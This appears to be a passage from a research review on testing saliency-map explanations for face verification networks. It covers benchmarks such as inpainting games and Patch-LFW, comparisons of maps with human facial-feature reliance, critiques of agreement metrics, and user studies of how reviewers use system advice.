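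The eyebrows account for some of DISE's lead. On ResNet-101 at the 1 per cent rate, DISE changed the identity in 72.3 per cent of the eyebrow triplets, against 6.5 per cent for subtree EBP. Subtree EBP did slightly better than DISE on noses. Williford and colleagues explain that subtree EBP can't separate regions that the network treats as one, and that this network doesn't represent the eyebrows independently of the eyes. DISE can cover an eyebrow on its own. At the 5 per cent rate the gap almost disappears, with 98.1 per cent for DISE and 94.2 per cent for subtree EBP, so subtree EBP does find the eyebrows but marks too much around them.

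This test has a firmer basis than deletion because only the repainted pixels can distinguish the mate from the nonmate. If the nose was repainted and a map marks the chin, the map is wrong, however the network works internally. But the test shows only that a method can find the difference between two nearly identical faces. The method may still fail to explain why the network accepts an ordinary pair, where the evidence may be spread over the whole face.

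A program could also cheat without using the network at all. The mate and the nonmate differ only in the repainted region, so subtracting one photograph from the other shows where it is, and alignment puts the same region in roughly the same place in the probe. Repeating the game with a randomised network would reveal the cheating, because the program's maps would stay the same.

DISE may have had another advantage, because Williford and colleagues tuned it on the same test they used to compare it with other methods. They chose a blurred fill for its masks because it scored better in the game than a grey one.

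Filtering removes the most data. A triplet counts only if the network can distinguish the original person from the repainted one. The unaltered probe must match the mate, the repainted probe must match the nonmate, and both matches must clear the verification threshold. For ResNet-101, only 543 of the 3,648 triplets (15 per cent) passed, covering 84 of the 95 people.

This filter is necessary because a method can't explain a difference that the network doesn't detect. But it keeps only the cases in which one region is enough to change the identity, so the results don't show how the methods would perform on the other 85 per cent. Each network also has its own set of triplets, which is generally smaller for weaker networks, so DISE's fall from 0.438 on ResNet-101 to 0.202 on LightCNN may partly reflect different photographs. Comparing the two methods on the same network avoids this problem,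 since both were tested on the same triplets.

### Faces with planted patches

Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, make cruder changes, intended to make the system fail. Their benchmark, Patch-LFW, adds 27 patches of 16 by 16 pixels to the reference image at random positions. Allowing for overlaps, these cover roughly 40 per cent of a 112 by 112 pixel crop. The patches come from a stranger's face in a genuine pair and from the other photograph in an impostor pair, so that both images in the impostor pair contain parts of the same face.

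They chose LFW because modern networks make almost no mistakes on it, so nearly all the new errors must come from the patches. With ArcFace, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.5 to 66 per cent and the false rejection rate from 0.5 to 61 per cent.

The test then uses the saliency map to repair the image. The tester selects the 5 per cent of pixels that the map marks as most similar if the system accepts the pair, or most dissimilar if it rejects the pair, and restores the original values of any that belong to a patch. The tester measures the error rates again and continues in steps of 5 per cent. A map that finds the harmful patches early removes the errors in fewer steps, so a smaller area under the error curve is better. The table gives this area for false acceptances and false rejections, with the range over three variants for xFace.

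| | ElasticFace-Arc | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 4.06 / 11.99 | 12.96 / 17.01 |
| xSSAB | 2.57 / 8.04 | 8.34 / 12.64 |
| xFace | 1.63–1.76 / 4.81–5.12 | 4.58–6.86 / 5.31–7.83 |
| xCos, weight map | not tested | 9.27 / 11.60 |
| xCos, cosine map | not tested | 15.28 / 18.74 |

xSSAB is the method that Huber and colleagues propose themselves, a forerunner of FGGB that also sends gradients back from the embedding. It lost to xFace, which covers parts of the face systematically, on all four networks they tried. Their case for xSSAB is its speed, 0.24 seconds for a map instead of about 12.5. The result is all the more credible because it goes against their own method.

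xCos, an add-on module that compares two faces cell by cell, produces one map of how similar the cells are and another of how much weight each cell gets. The similarity map did worse than choosing pixels at random. Looking at the map would not have revealed this, so the test needed a random baseline.

Patch-LFW fills the picture with real skin, eyes and mouths, but the patches have hard edges and can land anywhere, so an eye may end up on a cheek. A program that only looked for sharp seams could find many of the patches without using the network, much as an edge detector can imitate guided backpropagation. Huber and colleagues argue that a method able to explain natural causes of a decision should also find artificial ones. If so, a method that fails on the patches is suspect. But a method that finds a stranger's nose pasted onto a cheek may still miss the slight difference in shape between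 two real noses that leads to an ordinary rejection.

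## Comparing the maps with the facial areas people rely on

Another way to test a saliency map is to compare it with the facial areas people rely on. Eye trackers record where people look, questionnaires and feature lists record what they say matters, and experiments that hide or alter part of a face show which parts affect their answers. A map may agree with one of these measures but not another.

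### Where people look

Dunn, Miellet and White (2024), in *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*, tracked the eyes of 40 super-recognisers (people with exceptional ability to recognise faces), three forensic examiners and 35 students while they compared passport photographs. The photographs in each genuine pair were taken about ten years apart, and face recognition software picked the most similar stranger for each impostor pair. In half of the 48 trials, participants could see only a small area around the point they were looking at.

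The students looked at the eyes more than the super-recognisers and examiners, who spread their gaze more widely and were more accurate. The examiners looked less at the eyes from their first three glances onwards, but there were only three examiners, too few to say much about examiners in general. A map centred on the eyes would therefore agree best with the least accurate group, so a tester has to decide whose gaze to compare maps with.

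Eye tracking can also miss features that people rely on. In *The Muslim Headscarf and Face Perception* (Toseeb, Bryant and Keeble, 2014), participants learned faces with either visible hair or a headscarf. Almost all of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point, fell on the inner parts of the face. But when a face learned with hair reappeared with a headscarf, or the other way round, recognition dropped substantially. The participants had evidently used the hair or scarf even though they rarely looked directly at it.

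### What people say matters

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an international body of experts, recommends that forensic examiners use morphological analysis, in which they describe and compare features across the whole face using a standard list. Towler and colleagues tested this approach in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* by asking people to rate the similarity of 11 features before deciding whether two faces matched. Rating the features improved accuracy on genuine pairs but not on impostor pairs. Professional examiners' ratings distinguished the two kinds of pair better than students' ratings did.

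In practice, examiners don't name every feature on the list. *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* reports what 120 practitioners said they had compared in a test with children's faces. They mentioned ears most often (63 times), followed by the nose and eyes (37 each) and the mouth (28). Only two people mentioned eyebrows, and 21 cited gut feeling.

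In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) showed 27 specialists two complete faces and a third, covered photograph of one of the same two people. The specialists had to decide which person it showed. They could uncover one feature at a time from a choice of nine, but they lost points for each feature after the first. One group chose its own features, while the software fixed the order for the other.

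Specialists who could choose which facial feature to see usually chose the ears, and they made 76 per cent of their decisions after seeing a single feature. Decisions based on the ears alone were right 93 per cent of the time. The figure for foreheads was 94 per cent, but it is much less certain because specialists rarely chose them. Across all nine features, the correlation between how often specialists chose a feature and how often it led to the right answer was only 0.24, which could easily be chance, so experts' preferences are an uncertain guide to which features would help them most.

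### What changes people's answers

The Bubbles method, introduced by Gosselin and Schyns, shows people a face through small, randomly placed windows and records which visible areas go with correct answers. CorrRISE tests a network in much the same way, using a similarity score instead of a person's answer. According to Kuuramo and Kurki (2025), in *Facial feature representations in visual working memory*, studies with Bubbles support the view that the eyes and mouth matter most for recognising a person.

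Kuuramo and Kurki altered features instead of hiding them. They blended pairs of faces from a set of 40, mixing each of seven features by a separate random amount, so a face might have nearly all of one person's nose but a mixture of both people's eyes. Twenty participants saw one blended face for a quarter of a second, waited one or four seconds, and then judged whether a second face showed the same person. A regression estimated how strongly a change in each feature affected their answers. After the shorter wait, the eyes had the largest weight, about 28 per cent of the total, followed by the mouth and the eyebrows.

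This experiment gives stronger evidence of which features people rely on than gaze or questionnaires do, but only for the features it varies. An oval window hid the hair, so hair could not receive any weight, even if people use it outside the laboratory. The task also tested memory, and people comparing two photographs side by side might use other features.

### People and face networks compared

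The most recent direct comparison, *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (Dunn, Varela and colleagues, 2025), uses eye-tracking data from 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers who studied each unfamiliar face for five seconds. From these data, the researchers reconstructed what reached each viewer's retina, with sharp detail where the viewer looked and blur elsewhere. They had nine face networks compare the reconstructed images with complete photographs of the person shown or of someone else.

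The networks did better with images based on typical viewers' gaze than with images based on random points, and better still with those based on super-recognisers' gaze. The odds of a correct result were about 21 per cent higher with the super-recognisers' images than with the typical viewers' (confidence interval 0 to 48 per cent). When Dunn, Varela and colleagues adjusted for how much of the face each person had seen, the advantage shrank to 4 per cent. These results show that people look at places with information that networks can use, but not that a network relies on the same places when it has the whole face.

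Kuuramo and Kurki used altered features for their comparison. They trained a classifier on the blended faces and estimated its weights in the same way as the participants'. Compared with people, the classifier gave less weight to the eyes (22 per cent) and relied more on the eyebrows, nose and cheeks. But it combined two standard statistical techniques and was not a deep network, so its weights are weak evidence about the systems that saliency maps usually explain.

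*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) compares network maps with published findings about people. The maps spread over the whole face, but the most strongly marked pixels were concentrated on the nose. The maps also differed considerably from person to person. Covering the most strongly marked 1 per cent of pixels lowered similarity by 0.115, compared with 0.029 for random covering. If networks really use different features for different people, an average human pattern is the wrong standard for any single pair.

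Some evidence used in recognition, such as the spacing between features, has no clear place on a saliency map. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered photographs of 48 women. In some copies they changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth, and in others they replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. Changing the spacing moved the embeddings of two networks further than replacing features did. This was partly because the spacing changes altered more of the picture, but the networks amplified that difference.

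Strehle and colleagues collected no new human data. They connect their result to a large body of research showing that people, too, are sensitive to spacing, and they cite work by Abudarham, Yovel and colleagues, which found that face networks are sensitive to features critical for human recognition. Spacing is a problem for saliency maps because, if the distance between nose and mouth matters, a map can colour the nose, the mouth or the skin between them without showing that the evidence is the distance.

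The measures conflict most clearly on eyebrows. In *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that recognised 512 people with 86.5 per cent accuracy. They then blacked out one feature at a time and separately measured how strongly Grad-CAM marked each feature in the intact photographs. The table compares the averages over their three datasets with the answers from the 120 practitioners.

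| | Practitioners who named it | Fall in network accuracy when blacked out | Grad-CAM weight (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 2% | 43.0 points | 61 |
| Eyes | 31% | 30.1 points | 69 |
| Mouth | 23% | 20.3 points | 72 |
| Nose | 31% | 14.5 points | 71 |

Covering the eyebrows reduced performance most, although their mask was half the size of the others. Zhang and colleagues note that this agrees with an experiment by Sadr and colleagues, in which people recognised familiar faces less well without eyebrows than without eyes. But Grad-CAM highlighted the eyebrows least, which Zhang and colleagues say agrees with eye-tracking studies, in which people look at eyebrows less than at other features. Researchers who choose the human study for comparison after seeing their results can therefore claim human agreement for either ranking of the eyebrows.

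The masking result itself depends on how the feature is hidden. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the features instead, blurring the eyebrows reduced performance less than blurring any other feature, even at the strongest blur. They suggest that the network needs the position of the eyebrows but not their detailed appearance. A black bar above the eyes may also disrupt the network regardless of what it covers. Masks of the same sizes in random places reduced performance by only 6 points on average, but that comparison doesn't rule out a particular effect of masks above the eyes.

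### Scoring the agreement

Once a tester has chosen a yardstick, agreement still needs a number. A simple one is the share of a map's total value that falls inside a region $R$ that people use:

$$q_R = \frac{\sum_{p\in R} S(p)}{\sum_p S(p)}$$

Here $S(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, which is never negative. If the nose covers 8 per cent of the crop and receives 24 per cent of the map's total value, it gets three times as much as it would in an even map. But a map that always highlights the same spot in the centre might score just as high, so the tester needs that map's score too.

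Measuring overlap requires a cut-off to turn the map into a marked area. Suppose people outline a nose of 1,200 pixels, and the map's top 600 pixels all lie inside it. The overlap is 600/1,200, or 0.50, even though every marked pixel is on the nose. As Williford and colleagues recognised in their inpainting game, the network may not use the other half of the nose. The cut-off also affects which features seem to matter. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, the maps covered the whole face at a low cut-off and mainly the nose at a high one.

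A third option is to rank the regions by importance and correlate the ranks. In the table above, Grad-CAM's ranking has a correlation of 0.32 with the practitioners' ranking but −0.80 with the ranking by damage from masking. The map therefore matches people's judgement here more closely than it matches the behaviour of the network it is supposed to explain. But four regions are too few for a reliable result, since 4 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower by chance. With 13 regions, 95 per cent of chance correlations fall between about −0.56 and 0.56.

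Comparing lists of weights needs similar care. Kuuramo and Kurki measured the agreement between people's weights and the classifier's with a cosine, which averaged 0.78. Lists of positive numbers always have a positive cosine, so this figure means little without the score that equal weights would get against the same people's weights. For example, if a person gave the eyes 28 per cent and the other six features 12 per cent each, a model that weighted all seven features equally would score 0.93. That score isn't directly comparable with 0.78, because individual participants' weights are noisier than those in the example.

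The highest score a tester can expect depends on how well people agree with one another. Among the 120 practitioners, 52.5 per cent named the ears. The chance that two of them, picked at random, either both named the ears or both left them out is therefore

$$0.525^2 + 0.475^2 = 0.50$$

which is no better than tossing coins. For eyebrows the same calculation gives 0.97, but only because hardly anyone mentioned them. A long list of features that nobody names would push up the average agreement without showing any shared view of what matters.

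A tester can correlate each person's map with every other person's. If the average correlation is 0.50, a saliency map that averages 0.45 against individual people's maps matches them about as well as another person's map would. A saliency map can also score higher than 0.50. If each person's map consists of a shared pattern plus personal variation of equal size, a map containing only the shared pattern would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.50}$, or about 0.71, with each person's map.

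### A method built from facial regions

Some methods explain a network in terms of human facial features from the start. In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) use MediaPipe, a program that locates facial landmarks, to divide the image into 13 regions, one of which is the background. They aim to explain the network in terms people understand while keeping the explanation faithful. They tested the method on two FaceNet networks, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace collection and one on VGGFace2.

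The first stage looks for the regions that matter to the network in general:

1. Take one photograph and use KernelSHAP to estimate how much each region affects each of the 512 numbers in the embedding.
2. Ignore the signs and add up the 512 values, which gives one importance score per region.
3. Rank the 13 regions by this score.
4. Repeat with 200 photographs and combine the rankings with a Borda count, a voting system in which a higher rank earns more points.
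5. Keep the top eight regions.

With only 13 regions, KernelSHAP doesn't need random sampling.

The second stage explains the similarity score for a pair of photographs. In single removal, the program blacks out the same region in both photographs, records the change in the score, then restores the region before trying the next. In greedy removal, it finds the region whose loss lowers the score most, leaves it blacked out, and repeats the search among the remaining regions. It stops when a further removal hardly changes the score or when it reaches a fixed number of steps. In a separate pass, the program looks for regions whose removal raises the score. Greedy removal can reveal that the mouth matters only once the eyes are blacked out, which single removal would miss. The final map averages the results of single and greedy removal, with similar regions in orange and dissimilar ones in purple.

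Blacking out the nose in photographs of two strangers may raise their similarity score because the black patches match. The method would then report the noses as dissimilar even if the network had ignored them. CorrRISE avoids this problem by masking only one photograph.

In the first stage, the top-ranked region for both networks was "B", apparently the background. The right cheek came second for one network and the right eye for the other. KernelSHAP doesn't correct for size in this stage, so the background may rank first simply because it is large. Doh and colleagues also gave hair and ears no regions of their own, partly because earlier research had found ears less influential than eyes. Any hair or ears left in the crop presumably count as background. The method therefore can't measure reliance on ears, the feature that the specialists tested by Hahn and colleagues preferred to all others.

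### How an area correction can reverse the ranking

Larger regions tend to affect the score more when they disappear, so in the second stage Doh and colleagues give smaller regions more weight. For region $n$, they divide the area of each photograph by the area of the region in it:

$$w_{A,n} = \frac{\text{area of } A}{\text{area of region } n \text{ in } A}, \qquad w_{B,n} = \frac{\text{area of } B}{\text{area of region } n \text{ in } B}$$

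They multiply the two weights, divide by the sum of these products over all regions, and use the result to scale the change in score $\Delta_n$:

$$C_n = \Delta_n\,\frac{w_{A,n}\,w_{B,n}}{\sum_i w_{A,i}\,w_{B,i}}$$

Multiplying the two weights counts a region's size twice. For example, if a cheek covers 1,250 pixels and an eye covers 125 in each of two 12,500-pixel crops, the cheek's weight is 10 in each photograph and the eye's is 100. The products are 100 for the cheek and 10,000 for the eye, so the eye gets 100 times the cheek's weight although it is one tenth the size.

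Suppose removing the cheek lowers the similarity score by 0.20 and removing the eye lowers it by 0.01. The table shows the values relative to the cheek's weight, so it omits the common divisor.

| Correction for area | Eye | Cheek | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.20 | Cheek, by a factor of 20 |
| Divide by area once | 0.10 | 0.20 | Cheek, by a factor of 2 |
| Product of both weights | 1.00 | 0.20 | Eye, by a factor of 5 |

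The uncorrected drop shows which region the score depends on more. Dividing by area once shows which region matters more per pixel, which is also a reasonable question. The product has no such clear meaning. Blacking out a region in both photographs removes twice as many pixels as blacking it out in one. That would justify a factor of two for every region, but not the square of its size.

The correction favours small features even when the network has no preference for them. If every pixel mattered equally, the drop in score would be proportional to the region's area $a_n$, and the corrected value would be proportional to

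$$\frac{a_n}{a_n^2} = \frac{1}{a_n}$$

The formula would rank the smallest facial regions first. Eyes and mouths are small and are also the regions people usually name, so the formula would make the map agree with people.

A method that scores only whole regions, such as the eyes or cheeks, cannot mark half an eyebrow and half a forehead, even if the network uses that area. Pooling the rankings also hides differences between people, which Doh and colleagues noticed in their own examples. Suppose the eyes rank first and the mouth last in half of 200 photographs, the reverse is true in the other half, and the nose ranks fifth in all of them. With 12 points for first place and one fewer for each place below, down to none for last, the eyes and mouth get 1,200 points each. The nose gets 1,600 and finishes ahead of both, although it was never in the top four for anyone.

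Such choices can therefore create a large part of the apparent agreement. Doh and colleagues don't compare their maps with data from people, so they report no agreement score that the correction could have inflated. Researchers who do make that comparison could guard against the problem by also reporting the uncorrected drops and running the method on a network with random weights. If the random network's maps matched the human data equally well, the agreement would come from the method.

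Doh and colleagues checked whether the maps responded to known changes by pasting a patch of one face into the other. The map usually changed to mark the patched area as similar, but sometimes areas outside the patch changed too. They attribute this partly to patches that overlapped several regions and partly to networks that process the face as a whole. If the second explanation is right, no division into regions can fully separate what each region contributes.

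Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues describe a method in *XAIface* that goes further in building human features into the explanation. It calculates features from patches around the eyes, cheeks, forehead and other named places. A simple classifier uses them to decide whether two faces match, and the program colours each facial part by its contribution. The explanation is easy to read, but it describes the simple classifier's decision and can't show why ArcFace, the network that does the recognition in the same system, accepted the pair.

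### From agreement to trust

People may trust a system more when its map marks what they would have looked at themselves. Written out in full, the argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. People recognise faces by certain areas, and researchers know which ones.
2. The saliency map marks those areas.
3. The map is faithful, so the network relies on them too.
4. A network that relies on the same areas as people makes good decisions.

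The first premise is true only for a particular measure and group of people, as the eyebrows and ears show. Whether the second holds when measured depends on the cut-off, the regions and any correction for size. The argument depends mostly on the third, but agreement provides very little support for it, since even a map that always marks the same spot in the centre of the face can agree with people.

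The fourth premise is doubtful as well. In the passport study by Dunn and colleagues, the students looked at the eyes most and made the most mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that forensic examiners, super-recognisers and face networks were equally accurate on a test of 20 difficult pairs, but they could have reached that accuracy by different methods. People who use the same method can also differ in accuracy, since two people can study the same nose and disagree about whether it matches.

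A hypothetical network that relies on the hairline shows how the argument can fail. It gives a genuine pair a score of 0.62, above the threshold of 0.40. Covering the hairline lowers the score to 0.30, while covering the eyes, nose and mouth together lowers it only to 0.58. Two saliency methods each produce a map to explain the decision, and a tester measures the share of each map that falls on the eyes, nose and mouth, the areas people are thought to rely on.

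| | Share on the hairline | Share on eyes, nose and mouth | Fits the covering test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 80% | 10% | Yes |
| Second map | 5% | 85% | No |

The second map agrees with human judgement far more than the first, scoring 0.85 against 0.10. But it is false, and someone who trusted it would expect the system to cope with a new haircut or a headscarf. The first map looks wrong, but it correctly shows that the system may not cope with these changes.

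The hairline is not necessarily bad evidence, either. The participants tested by Toseeb and colleagues relied on hair or headscarves even though they hardly looked at them, so a map marking the hairline would match what changed their answers but not where they looked. Hahn and colleagues suggest that specialists may underrate the forehead and hairline. A tester would have to measure this network's errors on people whose hair has changed to find out whether its reliance on the hairline is harmful.

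The best reply to these objections is that agreement with human judgement can help examiners communicate, even if it doesn't prove a map right. An examiner can explain a match to a colleague more easily with "mostly the left ear" than with scattered pixels. A map that follows named features is also easier to compare with the written description that FISWG's guidance requires. This is a good reason to prefer the more readable of two equally faithful maps.

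Comparing maps with the facial areas people rely on also helps to find unusual cases. If 99 maps mark the inner face and one marks the hairline or a watermark in the corner, that one is worth examining. It might result from a flaw in the network, a fault in the saliency method, or a useful feature that people overlook. Covering the marked area and seeing whether the match score changes can usually distinguish a fault in the method from the other two.

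But this search works only with maps that have already passed a faithfulness test. A tester who discards maps that look wrong and keeps those that look familiar would discard the first map of the invented network, and with it the only sign that a headscarf could cause a rejection.

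## Asking people to judge and use the maps

User studies show people saliency maps, unlike eye-tracking and questionnaire studies, which record how people compare faces without maps. In a preference study, people say which of two maps they find better. In a prediction study, they use maps to predict what the system will do with other photographs. In a decision study, they compare faces or review the system's matches, and the researchers measure whether the maps make them more accurate.

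### What each kind of study can establish

A preference study can establish that people find one map clearer or more convincing than another, but not that the map is true, because participants see the faces and the colours but not the network. The question can also be ambiguous. In *Visual Explainability*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) use the example of three maps of a cat. When asked which is better, one viewer may choose the cleanest map and another the map that best separates the cat from other classes. They may also disagree about whether a map should mark the whole cat or only its face. AlRegib and Prabhushankar advise asking many people the same question, guiding them with more specific questions, and not telling them what the researchers hope to find.

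People's reports of how well they understand a model need particular caution. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) warn in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that users tend to overestimate their understanding, which distorts the results of user studies. Their own work compares automatic measures on ImageNet photographs and does not involve faces or participants.

A prediction study checks whether people have learned anything about the system. Colin, Fel and colleagues gave their 2022 framework for such studies the title *What I cannot predict, I do not understand*. For face verification, one group could study maps of some pairs and then say whether the system will accept new ones, while a control group did the same without maps. The control group is essential because the system is usually right, so people can predict it quite well by judging the faces themselves. Suppose the system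 is right on 95 per cent of pairs and a participant on 85 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will give the same answer on

$$0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.815$$

or 81.5 per cent of pairs, although the participant knows nothing about the system. Questions about altered photographs are more revealing. Someone who has learned from the maps that the system depends on the eyes should expect it to reject a man who puts on sunglasses, even though a person would still recognise him.

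Knowing how the system works doesn't necessarily help people with their own task. A border officer may know that the system relies on the eyes and still be unable to tell two brothers apart. A decision study directly measures how much a map helps, but only for the task, people and system that it tests. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that reviewers' success at spotting false acceptances depends on the algorithm and its security configuration, so a map that helps reviewers of one product may do nothing for reviewers of another.

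### A preference test for face verification

Bousnina, Ascenso and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability*, designed a preference study for face verification. They tried it on CorrRISE and FV-RISE, a related method that also uses random masks. FV-RISE appears to be the method Bousnina and Ascenso proposed in *A RISE-based explainability method for genuine and impostor face verification* (2023). For each decision, participants saw a heatmap from each method and chose the better explanation or declared a tie. One part of the experiment covered correct and mistaken acceptances, and the other covered correct and mistaken rejections.

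To catch people who were not paying attention, Bousnina and colleagues repeated some comparisons and showed others with the two maps swapped. They excluded anyone with more than three inconsistent rankings. The screening removed one person from the acceptance part and nobody from the rejection part, leaving 22 and 23 people. The protocol can also detect circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but only with three or more methods.

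A method gets one point each time a participant prefers its map and half a point for a tie. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $n$ comparisons, its score is

$$\frac{W + T/2}{n}$$

| | CorrRISE preferred | FV-RISE preferred | Tie | Score, CorrRISE | Score, FV-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance | 254 | 215 | 191 | 0.530 | 0.470 |
| False acceptance | 259 | 251 | 150 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| True rejection | 270 | 277 | 143 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
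| False rejection | 281 | 286 | 123 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

Participants declared a tie in 607 of the 2,700 comparisons, or 22 per cent. Bousnina and colleagues conclude that CorrRISE explains true acceptances better and that the methods are nearly equivalent in other cases.

Even the result for true acceptances is uncertain. Leaving out ties, participants preferred CorrRISE in 254 of 469 comparisons. If they had chosen at random, a majority at least this large for one method or the other would occur about 8 per cent of the time. This calculation treats all 469 answers as independent, although they came from 22 people. Someone who likes large red areas will apply the same taste to every pair, so the real uncertainty is greater. The screening wouldn't exclude such a person, because their answers would be consistent.

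### Why a near tie reveals so little

A score close to 0.5 can result from many ties or from evenly split preferences. For false rejections, participants preferred one map in 82 per cent of comparisons, and their preferences split almost evenly between the two methods. Bousnina and colleagues interpret the scores for rejections as a sign that the methods produce nearly the same dissimilarity maps, but in that case participants should have declared more ties. Ties were most common for true acceptances, where the scores differed most.

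Perhaps everyone agreed that CorrRISE was better for half of the face pairs and FV-RISE for the other half. Or perhaps nobody could tell which map was better, and people chose at random instead of declaring a tie. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, would distinguish these cases:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The value of $\alpha$ is 1 if everyone agrees on every pair and about 0 if everyone guesses, but both methods can score 0.5 in either case. Fresz and colleagues use alpha to check whether saliency methods rank in the same order across different images. For the face maps, the participants would be the raters.

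Even strong agreement wouldn't show that anyone had understood the maps. The scores are relative, so two methods can get 0.5 each whether both are excellent or both are useless. CorrRISE and FV-RISE are also likely to share faults because they use the same masking technique. If both colour the background of a dissimilarity map, for instance, participants can't mark either down for it. Bousnina and colleagues expected similar results for this reason and say they knew of no technically different tool that made heatmaps for all four outcomes. FGGB and FAME also produce similarity and dissimilarity maps but don't use random masks, so a new study could include them.

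A test could also include deliberately wrong maps, such as the CorrRISE map of the same probe compared with a different reference image, or a spot drawn in the centre of the face. If participants chose the real map over a wrong one only half the time, they could not tell an explanation of this decision from a picture that has little or nothing to do with it.

### Preferences in other face tasks

John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, compared saliency maps with two other kinds of explanation. Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates part of a network, and feature inversion reconstructs a face from the network's internal numbers. They generated explanations for eight photographs, using networks that estimate gender, age or expression, and asked 101 people eight questions about which explanation helped them most.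 Just under half were deep learning practitioners, and 35.6 per cent had used or implemented explanation methods.

John and colleagues made saliency maps by covering parts of the face. Most people preferred these maps, but those who had used or implemented explanation methods did not, and people with practical experience of both deep learning and explanation methods preferred feature visualisation. John and colleagues suggest that saliency maps give a better overall view, while developers want to see inside the model.

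The majority's preference is weak evidence that the maps explained anything. One sample question was which explanation best helps people see why a person has an angry expression. This question is about the face, so people can answer it by looking at the photograph. A map that marks the frown will seem helpful whether or not the network used the frown. Another question, about why the person "is classified to be in his 40s", does concern the network, but nobody checked whether the participants understood it correctly. The study also used only one saliency method, so it can't show which kind of saliency map people prefer.

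*SNIPPET* (2024) describes a preference study that is closer to verification in that its task depends on subtle details of the face. Participants judged explanations of a system that detects deepfakes, which are synthetic or manipulated faces. The study compared Grad-CAM, LRP and two methods for transformer networks, attention rollout and Transformer Attribution. Most participants favoured rollout, though preferences varied with their background. Those with little or no relevant knowledge often felt that the visual explanations were not enough to help them understand.

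Rollout was the most popular method in the study, which is surprising because its calculation doesn't involve the detector's final answer. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, which describe how strongly each part of the image draws on the others. For a given photograph, rollout therefore produces the same map for "fake" as for "real", but a reviewer who wants to know why the detector called a face fake needs a map that distinguishes the two. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe this conflict between a clean map and one that distinguishes the classes.

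### Matching faces with advice from a system

Preference studies can't show whether a person who sees a map will catch the system's errors. Experiments in which people use automated advice to match faces come closer, though those described here show a verdict or a similarity score instead of a map. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a FaceNet network that was right on about 93 per cent of the pairs.

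In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 people, most of them young adults recruited through universities, judged 192 pairs of faces. They saw no advice for a quarter of the pairs. For the rest, they saw the system's advice and were told that the system was 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy, though it was the same system throughout. Advice improved performance overall, but the improvement was not statistically significant when people were told the system was 70 per cent accurate. When the advice was wrong, people did worse than without any advice. This result rests on only 14 pairs, because the system made few errors.

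As a group, the participants never outperformed the system on its own, although some individuals did. Carragher and Hancock (2022) reached a similar result with a simulated face recognition system in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*. People overruled many of the system's correct decisions, and Carragher and Hancock identify the human operator as the limiting factor.

Advice also changes how people see the faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of face pairs, and the volunteers' ratings shifted towards the decision they had been shown. Fysh and Bindemann found in 2018 that people used a system's advice even when told to ignore it. Reviewers would most need to notice the system's mistakes on hard pairs, but according to *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025), harder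 pairs make people less accurate and less able to tell whether the system's suggestion is right.

### When extra information increases confidence

Kokje and colleagues also tested whether more information would help. 75 people recruited online judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs they saw only "match" or "mismatch", and for the other half they also saw a similarity percentage. FaceNet classifies two faces as a match if the distance it calculates between them is 0.40 or less, so the minimum similarity for a match was 60 per cent.

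The percentages could have helped people to catch errors, because most wrong predictions lay close to that line. A reviewer who knows where the line is has reason to recheck a match at 62 per cent. Yet performance rose by only 1.13 per cent overall, and the gain came from pairs on which the system was right. When the system was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentages, though this could be due to chance. They were still more certain of their answers overall. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the extra information simply increased trust in the system.

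A saliency map could also make reviewers more willing to accept the system's decisions, whether right or wrong. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 pairs, and the system is right on 900 of them. With the map, they accept more of the 900 correct decisions and more of the 100 wrong ones.

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system decisions accepted, out of 900 | 810 | 855 |
| Wrong system decisions overruled, out of 100 | 60 | 45 |
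| Correct final decisions, out of 1,000 | 870 | 900 |

With the map, the reviewers' overall accuracy rises from 87 to 90 per cent, but they catch a quarter fewer of the system's errors than before and are no more accurate than the system on its own. Because overall accuracy alone would make the map look useful, a decision study has to report results separately for the system's right and wrong answers.

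Evidence from outside face matching is mixed. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations improved decisions, others in which they had no effect, and some in which people followed wrong advice more often. One proposed reason is that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust. If so, even a faithful map could make a reviewer less careful.

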